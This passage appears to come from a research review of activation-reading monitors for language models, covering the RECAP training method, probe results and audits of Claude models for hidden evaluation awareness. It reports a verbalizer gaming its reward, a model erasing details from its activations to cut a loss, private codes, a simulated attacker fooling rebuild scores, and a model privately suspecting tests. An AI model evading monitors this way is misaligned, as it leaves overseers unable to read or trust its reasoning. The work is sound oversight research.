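Dingeto tested two remedies that didn't work. The first rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the rebuild depended on. The reward went up, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

The second trained the language model to bring its activations (h) closer to their rebuilt versions (ĥ). If ĥ lacks a detail that h contains, the model can reduce the distance between them by deleting it from h. The activations became easier to rebuild because the model had deleted details from them. Even newly trained probes could no longer find details that had been readable before, though the model predicted text as well as ever.

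The method that worked, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches linear classifiers called heads to one layer during training. The model and the heads together minimise

L = L_text + w·L_heads(h, y).

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second measures how badly the heads use the activation h to predict chosen facts y, such as whether a particular word occurred in the last 64 tokens. The weight w sets how much the second term counts.

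The gradient passes through the heads into the model, as it passed through the probe in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments. The loss in those experiments favoured a low score on every prompt, but here the correct reading varies from text to text, so a model can't make the heads read correctly by shifting all its activations in one direction. Because the heads and the model could still adapt to each other, Dingeto measured readability only with fresh probes.

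In the story setting, RECAP made the chosen details fully readable in all five runs. New NLAs trained on these models described the details correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Without RECAP, fresh probes detected the chosen words with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80.

| Chosen words | Head loss | Weight w | Added text-prediction loss | AUROC of fresh probes |
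|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An added loss of 0.010 means the model assigns the correct next token about 1% less probability on average (a geometric mean). With three runs, this drop was indistinguishable from zero. For 512 words, the probability falls by 13% to 18%, a serious drop for a language model. The activations had only 768 entries, so the model may have had little room to keep 512 words separately readable.

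The first attempt with 512 words failed, but the training loss didn't show it. Most of the words were rare, and if a word occurs in 1% of passages, a head that always predicts "absent" is right 99% of the time. The heads reached a low loss this way, but fresh probes showed that nothing had become readable. Balancing fixed the problem by giving more weight to the passages where a word was present.

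### What the readable content is good for

Making the words readable only partly helped the text reader. When a new NLA read the Pythia model trained with RECAP, 44% of the words it reported were in the text, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. False words that affected the rebuild were still common, so private codes persisted, although they had disappeared in the story setting. A fresh probe with the same detection rate was right about 80% of the time, and neither larger readers nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between the NLA and the probe.

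Dingeto therefore suggests using probes to check what the verbalizer writes. Fresh probes ranked its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 on the RECAP model and 0.823 on the ordinary one. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with the false word that best preserves the rebuild score. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would cause. The probes still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.952 on the RECAP model, but performed at chance on the ordinary one.

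This protection covers only content that developers choose in advance. For words that the heads were not trained to predict, the probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. The chosen words also quickly become harder to read once training continues without the heads. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. After 2,000 steps, AUROC for the two groups of chosen words was 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 and 0.81 without the head loss.

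RECAP also needs correct labels. A computer can check whether a word occurs in a passage, but developers can't label a model's hidden intentions that way. A model may also store readable information without using it. When Dingeto altered the activation at the layer that the heads read, the model's behaviour barely changed. A larger model could in principle keep the chosen content readable in one place and do its reasoning elsewhere. Dingeto didn't test RECAP on any model larger than Pythia-160M (160 million parameters).

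### Text readers in safety audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying the models. Its interpretability team now considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, because it is concerned that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

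An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. When they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation, they read only 50 randomly chosen positions per transcript. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts for ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote down any suspicion. But in an evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. Random sampling usually missed the few sentences that expressed suspicion, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of it.
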